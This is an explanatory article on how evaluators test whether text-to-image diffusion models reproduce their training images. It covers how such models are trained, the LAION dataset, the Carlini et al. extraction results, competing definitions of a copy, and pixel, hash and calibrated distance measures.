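# Testing whether image generators copy: comparing text-to-image outputs with reference images

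## How image generators are trained and how a copying test works

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools.

Developers build an image generator by training a neural network on captioned pictures from the web, often hundreds of millions of them. The generator is meant to make new pictures, but sometimes it returns a picture from its training data, whole or in part. Researchers call a model's ability to closely reproduce a particular training picture memorisation. To look for it, an evaluator runs a copying test, which involves having the model produce pictures (generations), comparing them with a collection of existing pictures (the reference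 set) and counting the matches. The counts bear on copyright and on the privacy of the people in the photographs, but interpreting them properly requires knowing roughly how the generator works and how the evaluator set up the test.

### Diffusion, step by step

Many current generators are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to remove noise from them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this approach could yield pictures of high quality. With captions added, one round of training runs as follows:

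1. Take a picture and its caption from the training set.
2. Pick a noise level at random. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels, from barely visible grain to pure static.
3. Draw random noise and mix it into the picture at that level.
4. Give the network the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and let it predict the noise.
5. Compare the prediction with the noise that went in, and adjust the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that the error shrinks.

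The third step mixes the picture with noise using the formula noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise, where a falls from 1 (no noise) to almost 0 (almost pure noise). At a = 0.25, for example, the picture has a weight of 0.5 and the noise about 0.87. Predicting the noise is as good as predicting the picture, because subtracting the weighted noise from the noisy picture and dividing by √a gives the original picture.

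At the highest noise levels, the input contains almost nothing of the original image, so any detail the network predicts has to come from the caption and the weights. When thousands of different pictures fit a caption, the prediction with the smallest average error is a vague blend of them. But if the training set repeatedly pairs a caption with the same picture, the best prediction can be that picture. The ordinary training objective can therefore lead a diffusion model to memorize images without anyone programming it to store them.

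To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the image, and the program removes part of it and adds back a little new noise. This repeats until the last step leaves a clean picture. Ho and colleagues took 1,000 steps. Later methods need far fewer. The developers of Stable Diffusion used 50 when they evaluated it.

Stable Diffusion adds and removes noise on a compressed version of each picture, a shortcut from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A separate network, the autoencoder, first shrinks a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each to a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values each, which is 48 times fewer numbers. After the last denoising step, the autoencoder expands the grid into pixels again. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model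 Card* from CompVis, the research group that published the model, this compression loses information. Even a perfectly memorised photograph will therefore come back slightly altered, and a test that required identical pixels would find almost no copies.

### Prompt, seed and guidance

The prompt, the seed and the settings determine which picture a finished diffusion model produces. A network called a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which steer the denoising at every step. The seed is a number that fixes the random noise. The same prompt, seed and settings produce the same picture again, while a new seed normally produces a different one. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) therefore suspected a copy when many seeds produced nearly the same picture from the same prompt.

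Guidance controls how strongly the prompt affects the image. The common method comes from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), which trained a single network to predict noise both with and without the caption. For later versions of Stable Diffusion, the developers did this by leaving out the caption 10% of the time. During generation, the program makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference: guided prediction = prediction without prompt + λ × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt). *Generative Models* (2026) explains that a λ of 0 switches the prompt off, and a λ above 1 moves the result away from what the model would draw unprompted. The example code on the Stable Diffusion model card sets λ to 7.5. If one value of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided value is then 0.95, so a small difference in the network's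 output becomes a large one in the picture. If an evaluator doesn't report the seed and the guidance setting, others can't repeat the test exactly.

Autoregressive generators instead build a picture in sequence, predicting each pixel or image token (a code for a small piece of the picture) from the ones before it, much as a chatbot writes one word after another. OpenAI's (2025) addendum to the GPT-4o system card describes 4o image generation as autoregressive, in contrast to the diffusion model DALL·E. Newer methods related to diffusion include flow matching, which gets from noise to a good picture in fewer steps, according to *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026). An evaluator who compares only finished pictures can test any of these systems in the same way, but a search that exploits the starting noise may not work on all of them.

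### LAION and the value of an open training set

Most research on copying concerns Stable Diffusion, mainly because of its training data. The pictures came from LAION-5B, a dataset that the non-profit LAION published in 2022. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and selected images with alt-text, a short description for readers who cannot see the image. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI network that scores how well a text fits an image, to remove pairs with low scores. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text.

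Each entry in the dataset holds an image's web address, its text and some measurements, but not the image itself, which users have to download from where it is hosted. Schuhmann and colleagues also released search indices that let users find the entries most similar to a given picture.

Earlier training sets of this size were private. With an open set, an evaluator testing for copying can use real training captions as prompts, search for the original of a suspicious picture, and count how often that original occurs. The developers of Stable Diffusion did not remove duplicates from the training data for version 1. On the model card, they reported "some degree of memorization" and pointed users to a tool for searching that data.

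Without access to the training set, a match is harder to interpret. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, notes that the owner of a picture can fairly easily prove its use in Stable Diffusion, because the training set is public. For Midjourney or DALL·E 2, the owner would have to infer it from the outputs, which is itself a hard problem. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists prompts, captions and access to the training set among the aids that earlier extraction methods relied on. Researchers can, however, have access to training data that is not public. Carlini and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, also tested Google's Imagen, whose training data is partly non-public, but they did not print the pictures they recovered.

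LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 links in it to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs, to applicants who state their affiliation and consent to its conditions. Because the new version is a strict subset of the old one, someone who searches it for the source of a Stable Diffusion picture may miss an original that was there when the developers trained the model.

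### One photograph through the test

Comparison tests vary considerably in scale, but every evaluator has to decide which prompts to use, how many images to generate, what to compare them with, how to measure similarity, how similar an image must be to count as a copy, what a human should check and which rate to report. The picture that opens Carlini and colleagues' paper illustrates the effect of each choice. It is a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, used as her profile picture on Wikipedia under a licence that permits reuse. Stable Diffusion's training set included it with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz".

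The prompt was only her name, and Stable Diffusion produced a nearly identical portrait. For their large search, Carlini and colleagues used the captions of 350,000 of the most-duplicated training images as prompts, because models are much more likely to reproduce repeated images. This is a sensible way to find copies but a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users receive them, since few users type in those captions.

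Generating only one image per prompt can miss a copy that would appear with a different seed. The large search therefore used 500 generations per caption, 175 million in all.

The reference set was the training data, and for Lotz the relevant entry was easy to find. But a reference set can leave out some of the images a model was trained on. Carlini and colleagues put Stable Diffusion's training set at 160 million images, whereas the model card describes a first stage of training on LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, with over two billion image-text pairs. A generation that resembles none of the 160 million could still have a source in that earlier stage. The lack of a match is therefore evidence only about the pictures the evaluator searched.

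The next part of the test is the similarity measure, a rule that turns two pictures into one number. Carlini and colleagues used a distance between pixel values, on a scale from 0 for identical pictures to 1. Other evaluators compare descriptors, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each picture. Carlini and colleagues measured a distance of 0.031 between the Lotz photograph and the generated portrait. For comparison, they report that saving a picture as a JPEG file at quality level 50, a fairly strong compression, shifts it by 0.02 on average, so the portrait differs from the original by only somewhat more than a compressed file does.

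The threshold is the score beyond which the evaluator calls two images a match. Here it was a distance of 0.15, so the Lotz portrait counts as a match, at about a fifth of that distance. An image generated from the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" does not, because every training image is more than 0.3 away from it. Obama is clearly recognisable in the image, but this test counts only reproductions of a particular photograph.

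People then check the measure's results. In the large search, 94 training images fell within the threshold, and the researchers confirmed by eye that the model had produced near-copies of all of them. They also looked through the 1,000 top-ranked generations and found near-copies of 13 more images whose distance was above 0.15, bringing the total to 107. Webster instead used human judgement to remove supposed copies that were only textures or pictures without objects.

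Finally, the evaluator has to choose a denominator for the copying rate. Dividing 107 images by 350,000 captions gives about 3 in 10,000. Dividing by the 175 million generations would mix two units, because the 107 are distinct images and the model produced each of them several times. Either rate would apply only to the most-duplicated captions.

### Precision, recall and error rates

No threshold separates copies from other pictures perfectly, so evaluators also report how often the sorting goes wrong. A false positive is a pair that the evaluator calls a match although the model copied nothing. A false negative is a copy that slips through. Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 generations, and patient inspection shows that 20 of them are copies. The automatic measure flags 25 generations, of which 16 are copies:

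| | Copies | Not copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 971 | 975 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged generations that are copies (16 of 25, or 64%). Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of all copies that the measure flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of generations that are not copies but are flagged anyway (9 of 980, or about 0.9%).

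A stricter threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall. If it flagged only 10 generations and all were copies, precision would rise to 100% and the false positive rate would drop to zero, but recall would fall to 50%.

A low false positive rate can be misleading when copies are rare. At a rate of 0.9%, a test of 175 million generations would produce about 1.6 million false alarms, compared with a hundred or so memorised images. Carlini and colleagues needed a far more selective procedure. With their strictest settings, they identified 50 memorised images without a false positive. When they loosened the settings enough to catch all the memorised images they had found, more than half of the images they flagged were still memorised.

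They could not give a recall for everything Stable Diffusion has memorised, because nobody knows the total number of memorised images, including those that no prompt in the search brought out. Webster observes that studies of this kind typically report precision and the number of copies found. The 107 images are therefore a minimum for the model, and different prompts could reveal more.

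## What counts as a copy

Carlini and colleagues counted the Lotz portrait as a copy and the Obama portrait as a new picture. Other researchers define a copy differently, and the same batch of generated images can contain hundreds of copies or none, depending on the definition. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, concede that how similar an image must be to count as a copy is subjective and may vary with the observer and the type of picture.

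### Definitions from narrow to broad

The narrowest definition of a copy is a bit-for-bit identical file. This definition is of little use for generated images, because an image model will almost certainly not reproduce a picture pixel for pixel, as Carlini notes in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025).

Carlini and colleagues define a near-copy with a distance function ℓ and a threshold δ. A training image x is extractable from a model if some efficient procedure, which does not receive x as input, can obtain from the model an image x̂ with ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ. Without the condition on the input, a program that just returned its input would count as extracting every image. For ℓ they mostly use the pixel distance √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²/d), where aᵢ and bᵢ are matching colour values in the two pictures and d is the number of values.

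Their definition of "eidetic" memorisation adds a limit, k, on near-duplicates. An image is (k, ℓ, δ)-eidetically memorised if it is extractable and at most k training images lie within δ of it. A small k restricts the definition to images that occurred only once or a few times in the training data, which are the cases that worry privacy researchers most. To count near-duplicates, they lowered δ from 0.15 to 0.1, which still allows for JPEG compression and small changes in brightness or contrast. Most of the images they extracted from Stable Diffusion would fail the definition with k = 10 because they had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, although 100 copies among 160 million images is still less than one in a million.

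Other definitions use relative distance. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, call a generation memorised if its squared distance to the nearest training image is at most c times its squared distance to the second-nearest. They set c to 1/9, so the nearest image must be at most a third as far away as the next one. This works for their synthetic data, but not for training sets with duplicates. If a photograph appears twice, both instances are equally far from a generated copy, so even an almost perfect copy doesn't count as memorised. Most known copies from Stable Diffusion come from repeated pictures, so an evaluator would have to remove duplicates from the reference set first.

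Somepalli and colleagues define a generated image as replicating content if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image, even if everything else in it is new. They ignore minor changes like those from data augmentation, in which developers flip, crop or shift the colours of pictures during training. Later work has other names for copying only part of a picture, such as "local memorisation" in *TACO* (2026) and "template memorisation" in *Finding DoRI* (2025).

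Somepalli and colleagues left out similarity of style because it is highly subjective and typically not an infringement, and because many pictures, such as ordinary photographs, have no well-defined style. Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026) count it in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*. They call a generation a style copy if it keeps the overall look or texture of a training image but has different objects or geometry. Their evaluation set has about 25 exact or nearly exact copies, 200 style copies and 1,000 pairs without copying, so including style copies makes the number of copies about nine times as large.

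### Copying, memorisation, overfitting and membership

Evaluators observe outputs, but they often want to draw conclusions about the model or its training data. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) distinguish between what a model has memorised and what it outputs. They say a model has memorised a training image if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that image from the model, by any means. They call it regurgitation when the model outputs such a copy, and also extraction if the user was trying to get it.

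Copying can happen without memorisation. Cooper and Grimmelmann imagine a "model" that returns its prompt, so it can output any newspaper article or painting without having memorised anything. An image editor that returns an uploaded photograph unchanged has not memorised it either. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that repeats the first line of a Harry Potter novel because the user typed it in. Evaluators therefore have to make sure that the copied content did not come from the prompt.

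A model can also memorise a picture that no user ever receives. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which holds complete scans of books but permanently withholds some passages from readers. A company can similarly block certain prompts or outputs of an image generator, but the memorised picture remains in the weights.

A training run overfits when the resulting model does markedly better on its training data than on held-out data, which are similar pictures that the developers kept out of training. A model can apparently memorise some pictures without overfitting overall. The developers of Imagen reported that overfitting was not an issue, but Carlini and colleagues still recovered training images from it. The likely reason is that overfitting is an average over all the data, so a few memorised pictures among many millions barely affect it. Some theorists treat overfitting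 and memorisation as the same thing, and the two do occur together on simple data. In the synthetic experiments of Buchanan and colleagues, models began to fail on held-out data only when they began to output training samples.

A generator can also overfit without copying. For example, one trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs might draw only cats, all of them new. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, call this over-representation and treat it as a form of overfitting distinct from copying. By contrast, if a generator returned random pictures from its training set, every output would be a copy, but cats and dogs would appear in the right proportions.

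Membership means that an image was in the training set. Most members never reappear in a model's output. Carlini and colleagues trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny images, and extracted about 2.5% of the training images. An attack based on the model's prediction errors correctly identified about 70% of members, with a false positive rate of 1%. The models therefore responded measurably differently to most training images than to other images, even though few training images came out as copies.

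Conversely, a generation can match a picture that was never in the training set. If two museums photograph the same painting and a developer uses only one of the photographs, a generated copy of that photograph will also closely resemble the other. Cooper and Grimmelmann add that a model trained without any picture of Elsa, from the film *Frozen*, might still produce images that closely resemble her. Such images would not be evidence of memorisation.

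### A test for whole collections of pictures

Any good new photograph of a cat will resemble some photograph in a large training set. Meehan and colleagues therefore asked whether generations lie closer to the training data than real pictures that the model has never seen. Their test has three steps:

1. Measure the distance from each held-out picture to its nearest training picture.
2. Do the same for each generation.
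3. Pair every generation with every held-out picture, and count the pairs in which the generation is farther from the training data.

If the generator has learned well, the generation should be farther away than the held-out picture in about half of the pairs. A share well below half indicates copying. Suppose three held-out pictures have distances of 4, 6 and 9, and three generations have distances of 1, 2 and 7. The generation is farther away in only two of the nine pairs (7 against 4 and 7 against 6), a share of 0.22.

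Six pictures are far too few to rule out chance. For larger samples, Meehan and colleagues convert the count into a standard score, Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12), where U is the count from the third step, m is the number of generations and n is the number of held-out pictures. With 100 of each and a share of 0.35, Z is about −3.7, which would very rarely happen by chance.

The score describes the whole collection, so it can't identify individual copies. In the small example, the score would be the same whether the generation at distance 1 was a copy or a coincidental likeness. Rare copies also have little effect on the total. If one generation in 1,000 is an exact copy and the rest match held-out pictures in their distances to the training data, the share falls only from 0.5 to 0.4995. A large sample can also give a strongly negative score without containing any near-copies, if all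 its generations are slightly closer to the training data than held-out pictures are.

A single score for all the data can also hide copying, because copies in one part can be offset by poor pictures in another. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the data into regions of similar pictures and score each one. For one generator of handwritten digits, one region scored −8.54, a clear sign of copying, while another scored +3.30 because the generated digits were farther from the training data than they should have been.

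*Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) gives an example of copying that the test still misses. The generator in the example produces points in a plane instead of pictures. It returns an exact training point 40% of the time and a poor imitation otherwise. The test detected no copying because the poor imitations offset the copies.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose checking the neighbourhood of each training picture separately. Let B be a ball around training picture x, meaning all pictures within a certain distance of x. Let p(B) be the probability that a new real picture falls into B, and q(B) the probability that a generation does. A generation in B is a copy of x if q(B) ≥ λ × p(B) and p(B) ≤ γ. The evaluator chooses λ, which sets how many times more likely a generation must be than a new real picture to fall into B, and γ, which keeps B small.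 If one real picture in a million falls into B but one generation in 1,000 does, q(B) is 1,000 times p(B). In the constructed case, this definition gives the correct copying rate of 40%. However, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, it would miss the copying if a generator put a colour filter over its training pictures, because the filtered pictures would be far from the originals in pixel values.

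### Five hard cases

The definitions disagree most clearly on pictures that are neither obvious copies nor obviously new. The table applies each definition to five examples: the new portrait of Obama, variations on Hokusai's woodblock print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, a picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, a plain blue sky and a standard product photograph. None would normally be a file identical to a reference image.

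| | Near-copy (fixed pixel threshold) | Eidetic memorisation (small k) | Object-level replication | Likeness of style or subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New portrait of Obama | No | No | No, unless an object matches | Yes |
| Great Wave variation | Only if the whole picture matches | No, too many reproductions | Yes, for the wave | Yes |
| Darth Vader in Telford | No | No | Possibly, for the helmet | Yes |
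| Plain blue sky | Often yes | No, too many similar skies | Unclear | Yes, but it means little |
| Product photograph | Yes, if the photograph matches | Only if few shops use it | Yes | Yes |

Cooper and Grimmelmann use the Darth Vader picture, which DALL·E 3 generated, as their example of output that is not memorised. No film still shows him in a bicycle accident, so the model must have combined what it had learned about the character with what it had learned about such accidents. They acknowledge that the helmet might closely match one in some training image, but researchers usually compare whole pictures. Under the object-level definition, an identical helmet would be enough, so whether the picture is found to be a copy depends on whether anyone searches for that helmet. With Obama, the likeness itself can matter. Carlini and colleagues accept that new, recognisable pictures of a person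 could harm that person's privacy.

Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the title and artist of Hokusai's Great Wave, then removed words until only "painting" and "wave" remained. Every generated image still had a wave structured like Hokusai's. But a wave of the right shape in different colours can easily fail a pixel-similarity threshold applied to the whole picture. Because the web is full of reproductions of the print, nobody could tell which file the model had learned it from. Hokusai died in 1849, so copying the print needn't infringe anyone's copyright.

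A strict distance threshold can still produce false positives. When Carlini and colleagues compared about a million generated images with CIFAR-10 at a threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training picture, but many other training pictures were about as close. A real copy was slightly farther from its original, at 0.07, but almost all other training pictures were more than 0.2 away. The researchers therefore divided each distance by half the average distance to the 50 nearest training pictures, so that a match counted only if it was unusually close compared with those pictures. Under Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition, the sky isn't a copy either, as long as the generator doesn't produce that kind of sky far more often than it occurs in reality.

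According to Cooper, researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before claiming extraction from a language model, because a phrase like "two cups on the table" could turn up by chance. Image researchers have no agreed minimum for how much distinctive detail a match must contain.

Products for sale made up 17% of the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion. Many shops may use the same manufacturer's photograph, so whether it counts as eidetically memorised depends on k. White backgrounds can also make pictures of different products count as copies. If two pictures are identically white over 90% of their area, and the pixel distance within the remaining 10% is 0.4, a large difference, then the distance between the whole pictures is √(0.1 × 0.4²), or about 0.13. This is below the threshold of 0.15, even though the products may look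 nothing alike. Under the object-level definition, an accurate new picture of a mass-produced bottle could count as replication even if the model copied no particular photograph, because the bottle looks much the same in every photograph.

### Strict or broad

The main advantage of a strict definition is that a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Countless pictures would suit the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", as Cooper and Grimmelmann note, so if the output is nearly identical to one particular photograph, the model must have encoded that photograph. Carlini writes that he chose to report a minimum that no one could dispute rather than his best estimate of the average case, knowing that this would miss many memorised images.

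People can mistake the minimum count for an estimate of the total. One court filing cited the low count from Stable Diffusion as evidence that researchers had "largely failed" to extract expressive material. Carlini objects that the study looked for private information, such as faces, and that a search motivated by copyright might have found a much higher rate. This objection is a good reason not to use the count to measure how much art a model copies, but it doesn't weaken the individual matches as evidence.

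A broad definition better matches what owners complain about. Somepalli and colleagues focused on objects because intellectual property disputes are likely to concern them. A count of near-copies would miss an illustrator's character shown in a new pose. But a looser definition also counts more matches that have explanations other than copying. Cooper raises this objection to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper on language models whose headline measure counts matches of only five words, without control experiments to show how many are false positives. Evaluators of image generators can run such a control by applying the same measure to pictures from a model that never trained on the reference images. If they find nearly as many "copies" there, the measure is mostly detecting ordinary resemblance.

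Neither a control nor a threshold can determine how much likeness is too much. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that substantial similarity, the legal test in the United States, depends on how an ordinary observer sees the two works. Evaluators can, however, report exact and looser matches separately. Chen and colleagues use one threshold to decide whether a pair is a copy and a second to separate exact copies from style copies. Evaluators can then use the exact matches to support claims about what the model has memorised, and the owner of a work can use the looser ones to decide which generations to examine.

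## Comparing images pixel by pixel

An evaluator can compare a generated image with a reference image using only the bytes of the two files or the colour values of their pixels. Such comparisons are easy to explain and repeat, but they can miss a copy with changes that a person would hardly notice.

### File hashes and perceptual hashes

A file hash, such as MD5, is a short code that a program computes from all the bytes in a file. Identical files have the same code, but changing a single byte normally produces a completely different one, so file hashes are no use for checking generated images. A developer can still sort the codes to find identical files among billions without comparing any pictures. Webster reports about 500 million such duplicates in the English part of LAION-5B. But near-duplicates, which include resized and recompressed versions, make up almost a third of its two billion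 pictures, so file hashes probably miss more than 100 million of them.

A perceptual hash is a short code for the general look of a picture. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey cells, then writes 1 for each cell brighter than average and 0 for each darker one. The Hamming distance between two of these 64-bit codes is the number of bits in which they differ. Compression alters fine detail but hardly changes the brightness of a large cell, so the code stays almost the same. According to Webster, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 used a perceptual hash to remove duplicates from the training data.

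Because the code depends on where the light and dark areas are, moving them changes it. If the left half of a picture is bright and the right half dark, the code for its mirror image differs in all 64 bits. More sophisticated hashes have the same weakness. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Facebook's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash. All three were robust to compression but failed on rotated, mirrored and filtered pictures, and PhotoDNA and PDQ also failed on cropped ones. An evaluator can store extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions, but *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) found that using them effectively would require changing the match threshold substantially.

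Perceptual hashes also discard most of the picture, so different pictures can have similar hashes. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) lists patterned images as a weakness of the widely used pHash, and plain backgrounds and smooth gradients as weaknesses of another hash, Blockhash. A match is therefore a good reason to look at two pictures, but it doesn't prove that one is a copy.

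### The plain distance and its reference points

The pixel distance that Carlini and colleagues used, the square root of the average squared difference between matching colour values, keeps all the detail. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and one picture is 0.1 brighter than the other throughout, the distance is 0.1. Image files usually store colours in 255 steps, which gives a sense of how large the distances are:

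| Distance | In colour steps | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | Average effect of JPEG compression at quality 50 |
| 0.031 | 8 | The Lotz portrait and its source |
| 0.05 | 13 | Upper limit for copies described as nearly pixel-perfect |
| 0.1 | 26 | Threshold for near-duplicates within the training data |
| 0.15 | 38 | Threshold for extraction |
| 0.3 | 77 | The Obama picture is farther than this from every training image |

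Thresholds from different papers are comparable only if they use the same scale. Webster used a threshold of 0.12, but for the squared distance. If colour values ran from 0 to 1, that would correspond to an unsquared distance of 0.35, which is very loose. If they ran from −1 to 1, a common range for diffusion models, it would correspond to about 0.17 on the scale in the table. The second range fits Webster's description of the threshold as slightly more relaxed than that of Carlini and colleagues.

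### One wrong tile

As with the product photographs on white backgrounds, the plain distance can miss a serious mismatch in a small area. Suppose an evaluator divides each of two pictures into 16 equal tiles. Fifteen pairs of tiles are identical, but in the last pair, which covers the only object in the scene, every colour value differs by 0.5. The plain distance is √(0.5²/16), or 0.125, so the pictures count as a match at a threshold of 0.15.

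Carlini and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared generations from Stable Diffusion with one another, because many had the same grey background. They switched to a tiled distance, which divides each 512-by-512-pixel picture into 16 tiles of 128 by 128, measures the distance between each pair of corresponding tiles and keeps the largest. In the example, the tiled distance is 0.5, so the pictures no longer match. If the mismatched square were centred on the corner where four tiles meet, a quarter of each tile would differ and the tiled distance would be 0.25, still twice the plain distance.

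The tiled distance reduced false positives but didn't eliminate them. Carlini and colleagues found groups of generations that were close in every tile without being near-perfect copies. The tiled distance can also reject pictures that an evaluator would want to find. If a model reproduces a furniture photograph exactly except for the carpet in one corner, the numbers can be the same as in the 16-tile example. A masked distance, which leaves out the region that varies, would detect this copy.

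### Blue skies and real copies

Tiles don't help with pictures that are plain all over, such as the blue skies that dominated the first matches on CIFAR-10. For that dataset, Carlini and colleagues used a calibrated distance:

calibrated distance = distance to the nearest training image / (0.5 × mean distance to the 50 nearest training images)

A value below 1 means the distance to the nearest training image is less than half the average distance to the 50 nearest. The generated sky described earlier was 0.06 from its nearest training image. If the 50 nearest average 0.065, the calibrated distance is 0.06 / (0.5 × 0.065), or about 1.8. The real copy was 0.07 from its source. If the other 49 neighbours average 0.22, the mean of all 50 is 0.217, and the calibrated distance is 0.07 / (0.5 × 0.217), or about 0.65. Calibration therefore reverses the ranking by plain distance, making the real copy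 a closer match than the sky.

The calibrated distance depends on what else is in the reference set. If the training data contains 50 identical copies of the source, all 50 nearest images are 0.07 away, and the calibrated distance rises to 2, higher than for the sky. An evaluator using this measure would therefore reject many of the heavily repeated images found in Stable Diffusion unless they removed duplicates first.

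Some tests still use only the two nearest images, although a single duplicate can make them fail. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) counts a generation as memorised if the nearest of 4,096 training images is less than a third as far away as the second-nearest. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) describes a similar test that first removes duplicates to avoid this problem.

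An evaluator can also set the threshold using real pictures that the model has never seen. In *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured distances between held-out and reference pictures for each class in CIFAR-10, such as cats or ships. They set each class's threshold at the first percentile, so that only 1% of its distances fell below it. A class of similar pictures therefore gets a stricter threshold than a varied one.

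### The CIFAR-10 experiment

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of only 32 by 32 pixels, few enough and small enough to compare each one with every generated image. Carlini and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of the set, and generated 65,536 images from each model, about a million in total. The models took no prompts, so the researchers could not direct them towards particular images. Using the calibrated distance, they found copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the dataset, counting duplicates as one image.

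The 2.5% is the combined yield of 16 models trained on different halves of the data, so it doesn't show how much a single model memorises. A second test gives a better measure of that. Carlini and colleagues took two existing diffusion models trained on all of CIFAR-10, generated a million pictures from each, and found copies of 232 and 301 training images, or about 0.5% and 0.6% of the training set. Five GANs, an older type of generator that turns noise into a picture in a single step, each yielded copies of between 49 and 150 training images.

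The count also depends on the settings of the measure. Carlini and colleagues tried factors from 0.3 to 0.7 instead of 0.5, and between 10 and 100 neighbours instead of 50. The results stayed within 30% of the published figures, so they describe them as insensitive to these choices. For the main experiment, 30% either way is a range from about 900 to 1,660 images. By comparison, when they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the training set and trained again, the number of copied images fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986. The two counts can still be compared because they used the same procedure for both, but neither is exact.

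Later researchers have had trouble with the calibrated distance. For *SolidMark* (2025), Kriplani, Pham and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures with CIFAR-10 models and looked at the ten with the lowest scores. Most were blurry pictures of nearly a single colour, with no detail specific to any training image. This shows that a low score alone is weak evidence of copying, but the sample was small. If a million generations yield copies of only two or three hundred different images, 5,000 may contain just a few copies, and most of the ten lowest-scoring pictures would then not be copies.

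The measure can also miss copies. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) generated 50,000 images from each of two CIFAR-10 models and searched for matches with both the calibrated distance and a learned descriptor. The two methods gave very different results, and both missed many copies, so the study combined the best-scoring pairs from each method, up to 600 per model, and labelled them by eye. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports that pixel similarity alone was insufficient on CIFAR-10, and adds a second filter based on descriptors. For a small dataset, the most reliable procedure seems to be making a shortlist with pixel distances and then having people check it.

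### Crops, flips and shifts

All these distances compare each pixel with the one at the same position in the other picture. If a pattern of black and white vertical stripes, each four pixels wide, moves one pixel to the right, a quarter of the pixels switch color, so the distance is √0.25, or 0.5. A shift of four pixels switches every pixel and gives the maximum distance of 1, although the pattern looks the same.

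Ordinary photographs have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) cut a 28-by-28-pixel window from each CIFAR-10 training image, then moved the window diagonally by one to four pixels and searched for the nearest original. In their examples, a two-pixel shift was enough to make a different training image the nearest match. They point out that a model that stores slightly altered training images could easily pass such a test.

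Other changes cause similar errors:

- Cropping moves the remaining content to new positions. Webster found generations that were clearly copies to the eye, but went uncounted because their crop differed slightly from that of the source.
- Mirroring swaps left and right, and a model trained on flipped pictures can learn the mirrored version too.
- Saving a picture at another size is mostly harmless, because the evaluator can scale both pictures to the same dimensions. Zooming in is not. In a picture 512 pixels wide, a zoom of 5% moves content at the edges by about 13 pixels.

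One way to compare misaligned images is to try every alignment and keep the smallest distance. Carlini and colleagues note that checking Stable Diffusion properly would require this, because training used a random square crop of each non-square picture. A photograph of 768 by 512 pixels has 257 possible full-height square crops. If all 160 million training images had that shape, checking one generation would take about 41 billion comparisons, each involving 786,432 colour values. Allowing shifts of up to 20 pixels in every direction, mirroring and ten zoom levels would require 33,620 alignments for each pair of pictures.

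Carlini and colleagues considered it infeasible to compare all 160 million training images with one another by pixel distance, even without alignment. They instead searched for duplicates using a descriptor of 512 numbers for each image, which reduced the computation by a factor of more than 1,500. Trying more alignments also gives unrelated images more chances to match by accident, so the evaluator has to tighten the threshold.

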